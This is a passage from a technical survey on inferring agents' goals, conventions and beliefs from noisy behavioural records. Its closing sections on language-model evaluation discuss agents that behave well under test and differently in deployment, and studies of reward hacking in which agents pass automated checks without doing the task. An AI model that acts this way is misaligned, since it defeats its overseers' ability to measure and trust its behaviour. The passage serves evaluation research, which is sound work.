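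The observer can get around this by asking about the same feature in many different situations. Take a random situation and a second one that differs from it only in feature 1. All the other features contribute equally to both, so the agent's two actions differ exactly when feature 1 belongs to the subset. The comparison gives the right bit if both records are correct or both are wrong, which has probability

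0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Seventeen such pairs per feature are enough for 1,000 features. All the features can share the same 17 random situations as the first members of their pairs, so the total is about 17,000 tests. This method is more sensitive to the noise rate than repetition is. At 45 percent noise, a pair is right only 50.5 percent of the time, while a single fresh record is right 55 percent of the time, so the pairs need about a hundred times as many votes as repetition does.

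### Errors that someone has placed

Suppose an adversary can corrupt the records for up to 5 percent of all possible situations, but must choose them before the observer runs any tests. Single-feature tests are then worthless, because they use only 1,000 situations and the adversary can corrupt the records for all of them. Random pairs still work. Each member of a pair, taken by itself, is a random situation, so its record is corrupted at most 5 percent of the time, and the pair misleads the observer at most 10 percent of the time.

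This protection fails when the adversary can corrupt a quarter of the situations. Suppose it reverses the record whenever features 1 and 2 are both present. Pairs that differ in feature 1 now mislead the observer half the time. No method can identify the goal from this record, because three subsets each match it in 75 percent of situations: the true one, the true one with feature 1 added or removed, and the true one with feature 2 added or removed. With random errors at the same rate, only the true subset would match 75 percent of the time.

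An observer can still find all the candidates. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published an algorithm that lists every subset whose match with the record exceeds one half by a chosen margin, in time polynomial in the number of features and in 1 divided by the margin. At most 25 subsets can match a record in 60 percent of situations or more, so the list is short. The pair method has the weakness that either of two records may be wrong. Goldreich and Levin replace one of the two with a guess. For 1,000 features and a 60 percent match, a simplified later version of their algorithm works like this:

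1. Pick 16 random situations and guess the right action in each. There are 65,536 possible sets of guesses, and one of them is correct for any given subset.
2. Add the 16 situations together in every combination, which gives 65,535 situations. Adding up the guesses in the same way gives the right action in each of these, provided that the guesses are correct.
3. Change feature 1 in each combined situation, look up the record for the result and compare it with the action from step 2. Each comparison is a vote on feature 1, and it is right whenever that single record is.
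4. Do the same for every feature, take the majorities and test the resulting subset on new random situations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every set of guesses.

Any two of the combined situations are independent, which is enough to make the majorities reliable even though the full set is not independent. Each run has at least a 60 percent chance of finding a given qualifying subset, so several runs will almost certainly find them all. The observer can then usually pick the right subset from the list using about ten records checked by hand.

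Choosing the situations also helps with some goals that are hard to infer even from perfect records. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour used the Goldreich-Levin method to learn decision trees in polynomial time, and Jeffrey Jackson later did the same for lists of triggers. Both results guarantee accurate predictions when all situations are equally likely. For these goals, an observer gains more from choosing situations than from removing noise from the record. Neither helps with an assistant that encrypts each situation before it decides, because a secure cipher stays secure even when an observer chooses its inputs.

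*Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (Peng, 2026) proves a gap between learning from samples and learning from queries for a wider family of hidden structures. The hidden object is a set of bit strings with a strong regularity under addition. For a parity agent, for example, writing the right action after each situation produces a set of strings in which the sum of any three is also in the set. The observer has access to a corrupted version of the hidden set, with some members missing and some false ones added. The observer must roughly describe the original by finding a linear subspace that is no larger than the hidden set and can cover it with a few shifted copies.

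Peng proves that polynomially many random members of the corrupted set contain enough information for this. But if LPN is hard at a suitable constant noise rate, no polynomial-time method can extract even a rough description from them. This holds even when only one hidden set fits the evidence and the observer knows its size. If the observer can also ask whether a string of its choice belongs to the corrupted set, polynomial time is enough for any fixed degree of regularity and level of corruption. The errors are persistent, so repeating a question gives the same answer, and the whole benefit comes from choosing what to ask. For example, the observer can add up three strings it has seen and ask whether the sum is also in the set.

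Queries have limits in this setting too. An observer who doesn't know the size of the hidden set may need exponentially many samples and queries to recover it exactly if the number of errors can reach a third of that size. The observer can still find a rough description in polynomial time.

### Chosen comparisons and ordinary trade-offs

Active observation also helps with goals that weigh one feature against another. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study a person who says which of two options is better, valuing each by a weighted sum of its features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The learner may want to predict which option the person truly prefers or to recover the weights. The person sometimes answers wrongly, and does so more often when the two options are closer in value.

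| | Predicting preferences | Recovering the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, no noise | efficient | impossible for some collections of pairs |
| Passive, with noise | efficient only for some collections of pairs | efficient if the noise has a known, suitable form and the pairs vary enough |
| Active, no noise | efficient | efficient |
| Active, with noise | efficient under conditions on the noise | efficient for known noise such as Boltzmann noise |

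("Efficient" here means that a polynomial number of answers is enough.)

An analyst can predict choices well without being able to recover the preferences behind them if the recorded choices involve no trade-offs. Suppose an assistant's replies differ in accuracy and speed, and in every recorded pair one reply is both more accurate and faster. Everyone who cares about both prefers that reply, however they weigh the two. An analyst can predict all such choices perfectly without learning how much speed the person choosing would give up for accuracy.

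Noise can help an observer recover the weights, because a Boltzmann-rational person's choice frequencies reveal the sizes of the value gaps, from which the weights can be inferred. Zhu and colleagues proved this for Boltzmann noise, and Ge and colleagues extended the result to other forms of noise.

The same noise hurts prediction when the options are nearly tied. If the person picks the better of two replies only 50.1 percent of the time, it takes about a million answers to learn which reply is better. The rate can be even closer to 50 percent, so no method can guarantee good predictions for every collection of pairs from a polynomial number of answers. This failure is less serious than it sounds because the measure of error counts a mistake about two almost equal replies as heavily as any other, even though such a mistake does almost no harm to whoever relies on the prediction.

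An active learner can search for the weights. Let w be the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on speed. To test whether w is above a number t, the learner offers the person two replies, one with an accuracy of 1 − t and a speed of 0, and another with an accuracy of 0 and a speed of t. The first is worth w(1 − t) and the second (1 − w)t, so the first is better exactly when w is above t. If w is 0.7, the person picks the first reply at t = 0.5 and the second at t = 0.75, which places w between 0.5 and 0.75. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions determine w to within 0.001. With m features and a target accuracy of ε, the number of questions grows like m × log(√m/ε).

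When the answers are noisy, Ge and colleagues repeat each question and follow the majority. If no clear majority emerges, w must be close to t, and the search for that weight can stop. The closer w is to t, the more repetitions are needed. With β = 1 and w 0.01 above t, the person picks the better reply 50.25 percent of the time, and it takes about 150,000 repetitions to tell which reply that is. The method also needs independent noise on each repetition. If the person just repeats an earlier answer, the learner can add the same amount of accuracy to both replies, which changes the question without changing the difference in value.

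Asking about several situations at once can reveal which mistakes matter most to a user. Suppose an assistant has to follow one of two simple rules. One mishandles requests about shared files and the other mishandles urgent requests, and the two kinds of request are equally common. Knowing the user's preferred action in every situation doesn't show which rule is better, because that depends on which mistakes are worse for the user. In *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) let the learner ask about combinations of situations, such as whether the user would rather have the shared file handled well and the urgent request badly, or the reverse. They prove that with questions spanning k situations, the learner's shortfall from the best available rule shrinks like 1/k, apart from the error due to a limited sample of situations. They also warn that people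 may answer long questions less reliably, so a larger k may add noise in practice.

### What an agent's switch points reveal about its beliefs

Observers could not tell from past behavior which of two internal models the medical AI studied by Bellot and colleagues had, but they can find out by experimenting on the agent's environment. Richens and Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an observer who knows an agent's utility can determine its causal model from its responses to enough *interventions*. An intervention sets or changes a variable from outside, as when doctors give patients a drug instead of observing those who already take it.

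Suppose treatment P cures only type 1 patients and treatment Q cures only type 2 patients. The agent can't see a patient's type, and it gets a utility of 1 for each cure. The observer wants to know r, the probability of type 1 that the agent's choices imply for patients who receive a second drug. The observer announces a lottery. With probability q the patient gets the drug, and otherwise an intervention makes the patient type 2. P then works with probability qr and Q with probability 1 − qr. As q rises from 0 to 1, the agent switches from Q to P at the point where the two are equal, which is

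q = 1/(2r)

If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then r is 0.8. (If it never switches, r is at most one half, and the observer can use a lottery that makes patients type 1 instead.) The observer can run the same test with patients who are denied the drug to find the corresponding probability for them. If that differs from 0.8, the agent is choosing as if the drug affects the patient's type.

Richens and Everitt turn this into a general procedure. It starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back to their causes, solving for one unknown probability at a time. For almost all decision problems that meet their conditions, an optimal agent's responses determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence utility, even though the observer sees only the agent's decisions.

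If the agent is not quite optimal, the observer can recover only an approximate model. Let δ be the most utility the agent ever loses compared with the best policy. With δ = 0.05, the agent in the example could switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the observer would infer an r between 0.76 and 0.84. More data wouldn't narrow that range. For small δ, the theorem's error bound grows in proportion to δ.

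The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent has to know which intervention is in force and do well under all of them, including interventions on variables it can't see. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that its utility depends on, which excludes most MDPs. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) addresses tasks where the decision does affect those variables. The observer must also already know the goal. The theorem takes the goal as given and infers the agent's beliefs, whereas IRL usually takes the beliefs as given and infers the goal. Levine points out that behavior can't reveal both without further assumptions.

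*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a companion result that varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. If an agent can pursue a large enough range of multi-step goals, its policy reveals how likely each situation is to follow each action. Levine adds that when the goals chain N smaller ones, the error in these probabilities shrinks like 1/√N, even for agents that usually fail. The world model recovered this way describes what the agent's competence implies and may not correspond to any distinct part inside the agent. *General agents contain world models* also notes that one can assign a utility and a world model to an agent that acts completely at random, although such an agent needs neither.

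Levine considers decision problems in which every variable has two values, the utility is known and the agent never loses more than δ. Levine asks how many experiments an observer who sees sampled actions instead of exact probabilities needs to determine the causal graph and estimate the probabilities to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on δ. Levine suggests starting with two variables.

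Finding a single switch point from samples is fairly easy. For a perfect optimizer, halving the search interval ten times locates the point to within 0.001. If each record independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, about seven records per step are enough. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses almost evenly near the switch, so the observer needs more data. At β = 5, about 2,500 choices locate the point with a typical error of 0.005. Recording errors that are equally likely in both directions do not move the apparent switch point, since a 50 percent share stays at 50 percent. One-sided errors do move it. For example, if the program records a tenth of the P choices as Q, the switch seems to come at q = 0.653, and the observer infers an r of 0.77 instead of 0.80.

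The difficulty probably arises in moving from one variable to its causes. To find a probability for a remote cause, the observer divides by that cause's effect on the utility gap between two decisions, and has to calculate this effect from earlier estimates. If the effect is only 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the gap becomes an error of 0.1 in the probability. With exact queries, any nonzero effect is large enough. The result of a finite-sample theorem would presumably have to depend on the size of the weakest effect.

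### Seeing the intermediate steps

An observer who can't choose the situations may still be able to see more of what happens in each one. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies how models learn from worked solutions. One of its examples is a parity with noise, in which the agent goes through the features in its hidden subset one at a time and writes down whether the count so far is odd or even. Each step has some chance of being wrong, and an error carries over into all the later steps.

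Suppose 50 of 1,000 features are in the subset and each step is wrong 5 percent of the time. The errors accumulate, so the final action is right in only 50.3 percent of cases. From final actions alone, an observer would need at least 15 million records to have enough information, and would still have to compute the subset from them. If the observer can also see the steps, about 50 records are enough. Whether the count changes between odd and even at a given step depends only on the feature the agent has just considered and on that step's own error, so the change matches that feature in 95 percent of records and any other feature in about half.

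The written steps help even when the final actions are fairly reliable. If each step is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the final action is wrong 4.8 percent of the time, about the same as in the standard parity example. But the steps make the subset easy to find.

The agent may also go through its features in a different order each time. Joshi and colleagues prove that their method works even if an adversary picks the order after seeing all the situations. The method uses the number of times the count changes between odd and even. When a feature from the subset is present, that number is higher by 0.9 on average, whatever the order, while other features make no difference. The number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the subset, and in the example a few thousand are enough.

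Neural networks also benefit from such intermediate steps. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a network trained directly on situations and noisy final answers failed to learn a parity. A network that also received the correct running parities as inputs learned it, since the last step then depends on only two of its inputs. Further training taught a network to do the computation without these hints. An observer can train a network with such hints only if the agent reveals its steps, because writing them requires knowing which inputs the parity uses.

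Joshi and colleagues consider two sources that show correct steps and always reach the same final answers, but by different routes. The situation determines which source's steps the learner sees. Either source would be easy to learn from alone, but if the rule that picks the source is hard to learn, the final answers can be hard to learn too, even when every record names its source. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Here too, active observation makes learning efficient. If the learner can request steps from each source for situations it selects, the number of requests it needs per source doesn't grow with the accuracy it wants.

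Written steps also have to reflect the computation that produced the action. Levine notes that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down.

### Situations that can't be staged

Many tests are easy to define but impossible to run. For example, creating a situation whose only feature is "a mistake could not be undone" might require risking a real file. Similarly, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that with language models, a comparison that would be informative in theory may not correspond to any text a person could read and judge.

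The observer can learn a parity goal without isolating single features. It can pick any change, such as making the file shared and the user new at the same time, and apply it to many random situations. A majority vote then shows whether the change reverses the agent's action, which gives one reliable equation. With n independent changes, Gaussian elimination finds the subset of features the goal depends on. If two features always change together, the observer can learn only their combined effect, but that is enough to predict the agent as long as they keep changing together. Ordinary users sometimes supply before-and-after pairs by accident when they edit one detail of a request and send it again.

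An agent that recognizes tests is a more serious obstacle. Levine warns that a network may behave well while people are watching and differently once deployed. Suppose "this is a test" is one of the features in a parity agent's subset. Every staged situation has that feature and real ones lack it, so in real use the agent will do the opposite of what it did in the matching test. An observer could detect this with ten records from real use, because predictions based on the tests would almost always be wrong.

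The agent could instead follow a harmless goal in tests, such as always asking for clarification, and a parity goal everywhere else. From a hundred real records, the observer could tell that something is wrong, since the agent would ask for clarification in only about half of them. But the tests would contain no information about the parity goal. To find it, the observer would have to make tests that the agent can't distinguish from real use, see the agent's intermediate steps, or return to passive records and face the computing problem again.

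## Inferring shared conventions from noisy records

An observer can know exactly what a group of cooperating agents want and still not know how they coordinate. Drivers in Britain and France share the goal of avoiding collisions but keep to different sides of the road. A *convention* is a rule that works because all the agents follow it, although another rule would have served as well. The observer therefore can't infer the convention from the goal and has to find it in the record of what the agents did.

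### A code for four kinds of request

Suppose one assistant reads incoming requests and a second one handles them. There are four equally common kinds of request, and the first assistant can send one of four signals (A, B, C or D). Both assistants earn 1 if the second treats the request as the right kind, and 0 otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games like this in his 1969 book on convention.

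Any code that gives each kind of request its own signal earns the full reward, as long as both assistants use it. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such codes. A record of requests and outcomes fits all of them equally well, however long and accurate it is, so the observer has to see the signals to identify the code. Knowing the goal still helps a little, because it rules out the 232 of 256 possible assignments that use a signal more than once. Once the observer knows the signals for three kinds of request, the fourth follows by elimination.

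Three exchanges recorded without error are enough to identify the code if they involve three different kinds of request. When requests arrive at random, the observer needs 4.3 exchanges on average to see three kinds, and ten are enough 99 percent of the time. If the recording program mislabels 5 percent of the signals, replacing each with one of the other three letters at random, the observer should pick the code that matches the most records. That choice is right 99 percent of the time after 12 exchanges. At a noise rate of 20 percent, the same accuracy takes about 22 exchanges. The record becomes useless only at 75 percent, where all four letters are equally likely whatever the assistant sent.

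The observer can take each kind of request separately and look for its most frequent signal, so the computation isn't hard even with 1,000 kinds of request and 1,000 signals, which allow about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible codes.

Consistent errors are more dangerous when inferring conventions than when inferring goals. If a program swaps "ask" and "answer" every time, the assistant will seem to question clear requests and guess at ambiguous ones, and an analyst may suspect a fault. If the program always swaps A and B, the result is another of the 24 codes, which makes as much sense as the real one.

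### Conventions with memory

Many conventions depend on what has already happened. In a negotiation, for example, an offer may be valid only after a request, and an acceptance only after an offer. A *finite automaton* can represent such rules. It has a fixed number of internal states, and each symbol in a message moves it from one state to another. The message is valid if the automaton ends in a state marked as accepting. A *probabilistic* automaton also gives each state a probability for each possible next symbol, so it can generate messages. A similar model, the *hidden Markov model*, moves at random between hidden states, and each state produces a visible symbol with certain probabilities.

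Some automata are hard to learn even from perfect records. Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that a fast method for learning every finite automaton from correctly labeled examples would break several well-known public-key cryptosystems.

For other conventions, noise does make the difference. Suppose two programs exchange strings of 999 data bits followed by a check bit, which is the parity of the data bits at certain agreed positions. Ordinary communication protocols also use check bits, but they normally publish the positions. An automaton with about 2,000 states can generate these strings, because it only has to track its place in the string and whether the number of 1s so far at the agreed positions is even or odd.

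*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) used this construction to connect automata with learning parity with noise (LPN). If every check bit is right, Gaussian elimination finds the positions from about a thousand strings. If 5 percent of the check bits are wrong, each string is an LPN sample, so a fast method for learning all probabilistic automata would solve LPN.

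A parity rule is more plausible as a convention than as a goal. A convention only has to be shared by the agents who use it, so agents who want to keep theirs private can choose an arbitrary one without disadvantage.

The 1994 theorem is about learners that must produce an *evaluator*, a program that calculates the probability of any given string. An evaluator would reveal the convention, because the observer could use it to compare the probability of the same data followed by a 0 with that of the data followed by a 1. A *generator* only has to produce strings with the right probabilities. For generators, Kearns and colleagues could prove hardness only for a much broader class, the distributions that polynomial-size circuits can produce, and the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

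An imitator that doesn't know the agreed positions can still add three recorded strings bit by bit, modulo 2, to produce a new string whose check bit is right 86 percent of the time. This lets it take part in the exchange to a limited extent, but it can't choose the content of its messages.

### When hidden states leave a trace

Hidden Markov models can hide a parity with only four hidden states, if the transition probabilities may differ from one position to the next. Each state combines the current bit with the parity so far. When the next position is an agreed one, the transition probabilities are:

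| Current state | Next: 0, even | Next: 1, odd | Next: 0, odd | Next: 1, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, even | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, even | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, odd | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, odd | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The top two rows are identical, so nothing that happens later can show which of those two states the model was in. A matrix with two identical rows is *singular*, meaning its determinant is zero and it has no inverse.

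Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning Nonsingular Phylogenies and Hidden Markov Models*, identified singular matrices as the source of the difficulty. They gave an algorithm that learns a hidden Markov model in polynomial time if no matrix has a determinant too close to zero and no hidden state is too rare. Both limits may shrink polynomially with the length of the sequence. The algorithm recovers the matrices from the frequencies of small groups of symbols, mostly three at a time, which an observer can estimate from a noisy record. In the parity model, however, small groups of symbols contain almost no information about the agreed positions.

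Ordinary recording errors do not violate this condition. A channel that flips a binary symbol with probability η has a determinant of 1 − 2η. Determinants multiply, so a noise rate of 5 percent reduces the determinant for the visible symbols by a tenth. For conventions that meet the condition, a fixed noise rate below 50 percent therefore increases the data and computing time needed by only a polynomial factor. However, the condition requires as many visible symbols as hidden states, and Mossel and Roch acknowledge that many applications do not satisfy this.

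### Settling on the right language

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner that sees only valid messages can settle on the right rules. In his model, a *language* is a set of strings, and the learner has a list of possible languages. An adversary picks one and presents its strings in any order, eventually including all of them. After each string, the learner names a language. It *identifies the language in the limit* if its guesses eventually become right and stop changing.

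Gold proved that this is possible for every finite list of languages but impossible for some simple infinite lists, including the list of all *regular* languages (those that finite automata recognize). Suppose a convention allows either at most k clarifying questions before an answer, for some unknown k, or any number. The adversary shows exchanges with at most one question until the learner guesses "at most one", then adds exchanges with two questions until it guesses "at most two", and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails when that guess is correct. If it keeps making them, it never settles on "any number". The complete infinite record would determine the convention, so it is identifiable in the sense used so far, but no learner is guaranteed to settle on it after finitely many examples.

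False examples can make it impossible to identify a convention even when there are only two candidates. Suppose the two conventions differ in a single message, which only one of them allows. If the record may contain one false example, that message could be the false one, so seeing it doesn't show which convention is in use, and no amount of further data will.

Suppose one convention requires every exchange to end with a confirmation, while the other makes confirmations optional. A learner that knows at most ten examples are false can conclude that confirmations are optional after seeing eleven different exchanges without one. But if it knows only that the number of false examples is finite, an adversary can keep it from ever settling on a convention. The adversary shows confirmed exchanges until the learner decides that confirmations are required, then shows an unconfirmed one, and repeats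 this forever. If errors were random and occurred at a known rate, the learner could usually decide from the share of unconfirmed exchanges.

### Speaking a language without identifying it

In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed an easier task called *generation in the limit*. From some point on, the learner must produce only new, valid strings, but it doesn't have to name the language. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This includes every list of regular languages.

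Generation also tolerates some noise. Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, proved that generation remains possible for every countable list if the adversary inserts any finite number of false strings. One way to see why is that the most recent half of the examples will eventually contain no false ones, so the learner can rely on that half. But a finite number of errors in an endless record gives a long-run noise rate of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover a recorder that keeps getting 5 percent of its entries wrong.

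Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, found that generation is possible for every countable list of languages even if the false strings never stop, as long as their share of the record shrinks to zero. If the share can stay at 5 percent, generation is possible for any list of up to 20 languages, but not for every longer list.

Suppose, for example, that there are 21 kinds of message, with infinitely many messages of each kind, and that each convention forbids exactly one kind. The adversary shows all 21 kinds equally often. Whichever convention is true, only 1 in 21 messages (4.8 percent) violates it, so the record fits all 21 conventions. A learner that produces messages forever must use at least one kind infinitely often, and that kind may be the forbidden one. The errors in the record are far from random, because they are all of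 the forbidden kind. If errors were spread evenly over all kinds, the forbidden kind would be much rarer than the others and easy to spot.

Successful generation is also weak evidence that a learner knows the convention. Mehrotra and colleagues note that a program could pass as a generator of English by producing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on. A learner that must cover some fixed fraction of the language can't succeed for every countable list of candidate languages if false examples keep appearing forever, even if their share shrinks to zero.

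Uncountable collections of languages tolerate less noise. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang showed in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) that a single false string can make generation impossible for some of them, and that for every number i, some collection tolerates i false strings but not i + 1. Li and Zhang studied learners that must succeed after a number of examples that doesn't depend on their order in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026). They proved that one false string can still make generation impossible under this requirement, but that any collection that tolerates one tolerates every finite number.

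Butoi and Cotterell (2026) calculated how many examples guarantee success for finite lists of languages in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*. Without noise, a list of two infinite regular languages over two symbols, each recognized by an automaton with at most five states, requires 2²⁵ different examples, or about 34 million. Each false string adds at most one example per language on the list, so ten false strings add at most 20. For context-free languages, which allow nested structure such as matching brackets, no algorithm can calculate such a guarantee, with or without noise.

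### Agents that learn each other's conventions

Like outside observers, the agents may have to learn a convention from imperfect evidence, and their mistakes affect what the other agents do. In many studies the imperfection is *execution noise*, where an agent intends one action but performs another. To someone inferring intentions, this looks just like a recording error, but it also changes the outcome.

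Boutilier (1996), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, studied two agents who each choose left or right and earn 1 if they end up on the same side. Each action has a 10 percent chance of taking the agent to the side it didn't choose. Each agent sees where both ended up, but not which side the other intended.

When actions never fail, a simple method works quickly. Each agent chooses whichever option the other has chosen more often, and picks at random if the counts are tied. If their first choices differ, both switch and miss each other again. The counts are then tied, so both pick at random and have an even chance of meeting. When actions can fail, Bayesian agents weigh each outcome by what they already believe, so after two misses their counts are close but not tied (about 1.94 to 2.06). They then keep missing each other until an action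 fails. In simulations with failure rates of 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent, agents with more reliable actions therefore took longer to coordinate.

Boutilier's alternative ignores prior beliefs. An agent that sees the other on the left adds 0.9 to its count for left and 0.1 to its count for right. Two opposite misses then produce an exact tie, and the agents coordinate much sooner.

Another rule lets them stop learning. After each outcome, both agents keep only the conventions that were most likely to produce it. If both end up on the left, the convention "left" was 81 times as likely as "right" to produce that outcome, so they go left from then on, even if both had intended to go right and both actions failed. A misleading outcome still helps the agents coordinate as long as both see it, because they only need to agree on a convention, whereas an outside observer needs to find the one they actually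 use. Private errors are more harmful. If each agent had its own record and independently misread "both left" as "both right" 5 percent of the time, they would adopt opposite conventions in 9.5 percent of cases and never reconsider.

Agents can coordinate even without seeing each other's positions. In *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003) consider agents who always receive the same payoff as each other and observe nothing else about each other's choices. When the same game repeats, the agents can play at random for a while and then each repeat their action from the first round with the best payoff. Because their payoffs are identical, they all pick the same round. If two agents have ten actions each and only one pair of actions is best, 1,000 random rounds include that pair with a probability of more than 99.99 percent. The paper also gives a polynomial-time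 method for games in which the situation changes.

The simple method depends on accurate payoff records. Suppose the best pair pays 1 and all others pay 0, and each agent independently misreads 5 percent of its payoffs. About five out of six apparent successes will be false, so the agents will probably return to different rounds. To fix this, they can agree in advance to play each random choice 11 times and follow the majority of the readings. This requires 11 times as much data, but it reduces the chance that either agent gets any payoff wrong over 1,000 choices to about 1 percent.

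### Accurate inference and failed cooperation

Noise can do more damage when the agents' interests partly conflict. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Each intended action flips with a fixed probability. One type of agent uses the known noise rate to infer the other player's hidden intention, while a simpler type assumes every action was intended.

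The tests used noise rates from 0 to 25 percent, with 30 runs of 5,000 rounds at each rate. Two intention-inferring agents playing each other cooperated in almost every round without noise, in 80 percent of rounds at 5 percent noise, in 60 percent at 10 percent noise, and in 25 percent at 15 percent noise. The simpler agents' cooperation declined gradually, and above 10 percent noise they earned more than the intention-inferring agents.

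The agents could still tell accidents from hostility at 15 percent noise. They could treat up to two defections in five rounds as accidents, because a player who intended to cooperate throughout would stay within that limit 97 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a player who intended to defect throughout. But the other player meant to cooperate less often as noise increased. By the agents' own estimates, the chance that a cooperating partner would keep cooperating for five rounds fell from 79 percent at 5 percent noise to 61 percent at 10 percent noise and 26 percent at 15 percent noise.

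The decline in cooperation reinforces itself. An accidental defection sometimes convinces an agent that its partner has turned hostile, so the agent defects on purpose. The partner correctly infers hostile intent and retaliates. Each round of retaliation teaches both agents to expect less cooperation, which makes them less forgiving. An observer with a perfect record of intentions would find that the agents' suspicions were mostly right by then, although an accident had started the conflict.

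Agents that revised their model of their partner less often cooperated more. In shorter test runs at 5 percent noise, pairs that revised every 5 rounds cooperated 16 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for pairs that revised every 50 rounds.

Cooperation did not collapse suddenly against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. Its rule stays the same whatever the agent believes, so a mistaken belief can't permanently change what there is to learn. The intention-inferring agents cooperated more with it than the simpler agents, until the difference disappeared at 25 percent noise. Part of this advantage may come from knowing the noise rate, which the simpler agents didn't know.

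In the Stag Hunt, which is closer to a pure convention, both players do best if they cooperate and neither can gain by exploiting the other. Inferring intentions made little difference in this game, and cooperation declined gradually for both types of agent as noise increased.

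## Noise in behavioral evidence about language models

Researchers who study a language model's goals usually run the model many times, have a person or a program judge each transcript, and report how often some behavior occurred. That rate can vary or mislead for four reasons, and repeating the test helps with only one of them.

| Source of variation | Effect of repeating the same test | What helps |
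|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | averages out | more runs |
| Wording and context | remains | a wide range of wordings and contexts |
| Grader errors | remain | checking a sample of the grader's decisions |
| Different behavior in tests and in real use | remains | records from real use, or tests the model can't recognize |

The wording of a prompt affects a model's behavior more than most studies account for. Suppose a model asks for clarification 70 percent of the time on average across reasonable wordings, but the rate for any one wording typically differs from that average by 15 percentage points. An analyst who runs one wording 10,000 times will learn the rate for that wording almost exactly, but will typically miss the average by 15 points. An analyst who runs 100 different wordings once each will typically miss it by less than 5 points.

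Context can matter even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents to see how cheating, defined as passing an automated check without properly doing the task, spreads when agents share their work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A network's average cheating rate therefore depends heavily on how many agents had cheating neighbors. The 256 runs also aren't independent, because one early cheat can set off many more, so the usual formula for sampling error understates the average's uncertainty.

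Some changes in wording carry information, and averaging over them would discard evidence. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models once on each of 23 cybersecurity tasks under each of three prompts, producing 1,518 transcripts. The measured propensity to cheat fell from 33.0 percent under the ordinary prompt to 8.5 percent under the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. That drop shows how the models respond to explicit rules. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each of these increases comes from comparing 23 runs with 23 others and could be chance.

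Grader errors are observation noise in the strict sense, and an analyst can calibrate for them. When a model changes its behavior because it detects a test, the problem isn't noise, because the record of the tests may be perfectly accurate. The mistake is assuming that the model behaves the same way elsewhere.

### A rare behavior and an imperfect grader

Suppose an agent cheats in 1 percent of its runs. The grader catches 90 percent of the cheating but also flags 2 percent of the honest runs. The recorded rate is

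0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288

or 2.9 percent, nearly three times the true rate. About seven in ten of the flagged runs are honest. An analyst who knows both error rates can still recover the 1 percent with the channel formula, but the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Inferred rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
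| 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 2.88% | 0% |

If the analyst knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 1 and 3 percent, the agent could be cheating in anywhere from zero to about 2 percent of runs. Running the agent more often doesn't narrow this range. Grading runs known to be honest narrows it, but slowly. It takes about 800 such runs to estimate a 2 percent false-alarm rate to within 1 percentage point, and about 20,000 to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points.

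Checking the flagged runs by hand takes much less work. In 10,000 runs, the grader will flag about 288, and a careful reader will find that about 90 of those are real cases. The false-alarm rate then no longer matters, and the only uncertainty left is how many cases the grader missed. Reading 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs should turn up about one more case, which would put the agent's rate over the 10,000 runs between roughly 0.9 and 1.4 percent.

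This assumes that the reader judges correctly. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable. The benchmark avoids relying on either by planting loopholes in coding tasks, designed so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. This should remove most grader error for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also cheat in other ways.

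### Reading published cheating rates

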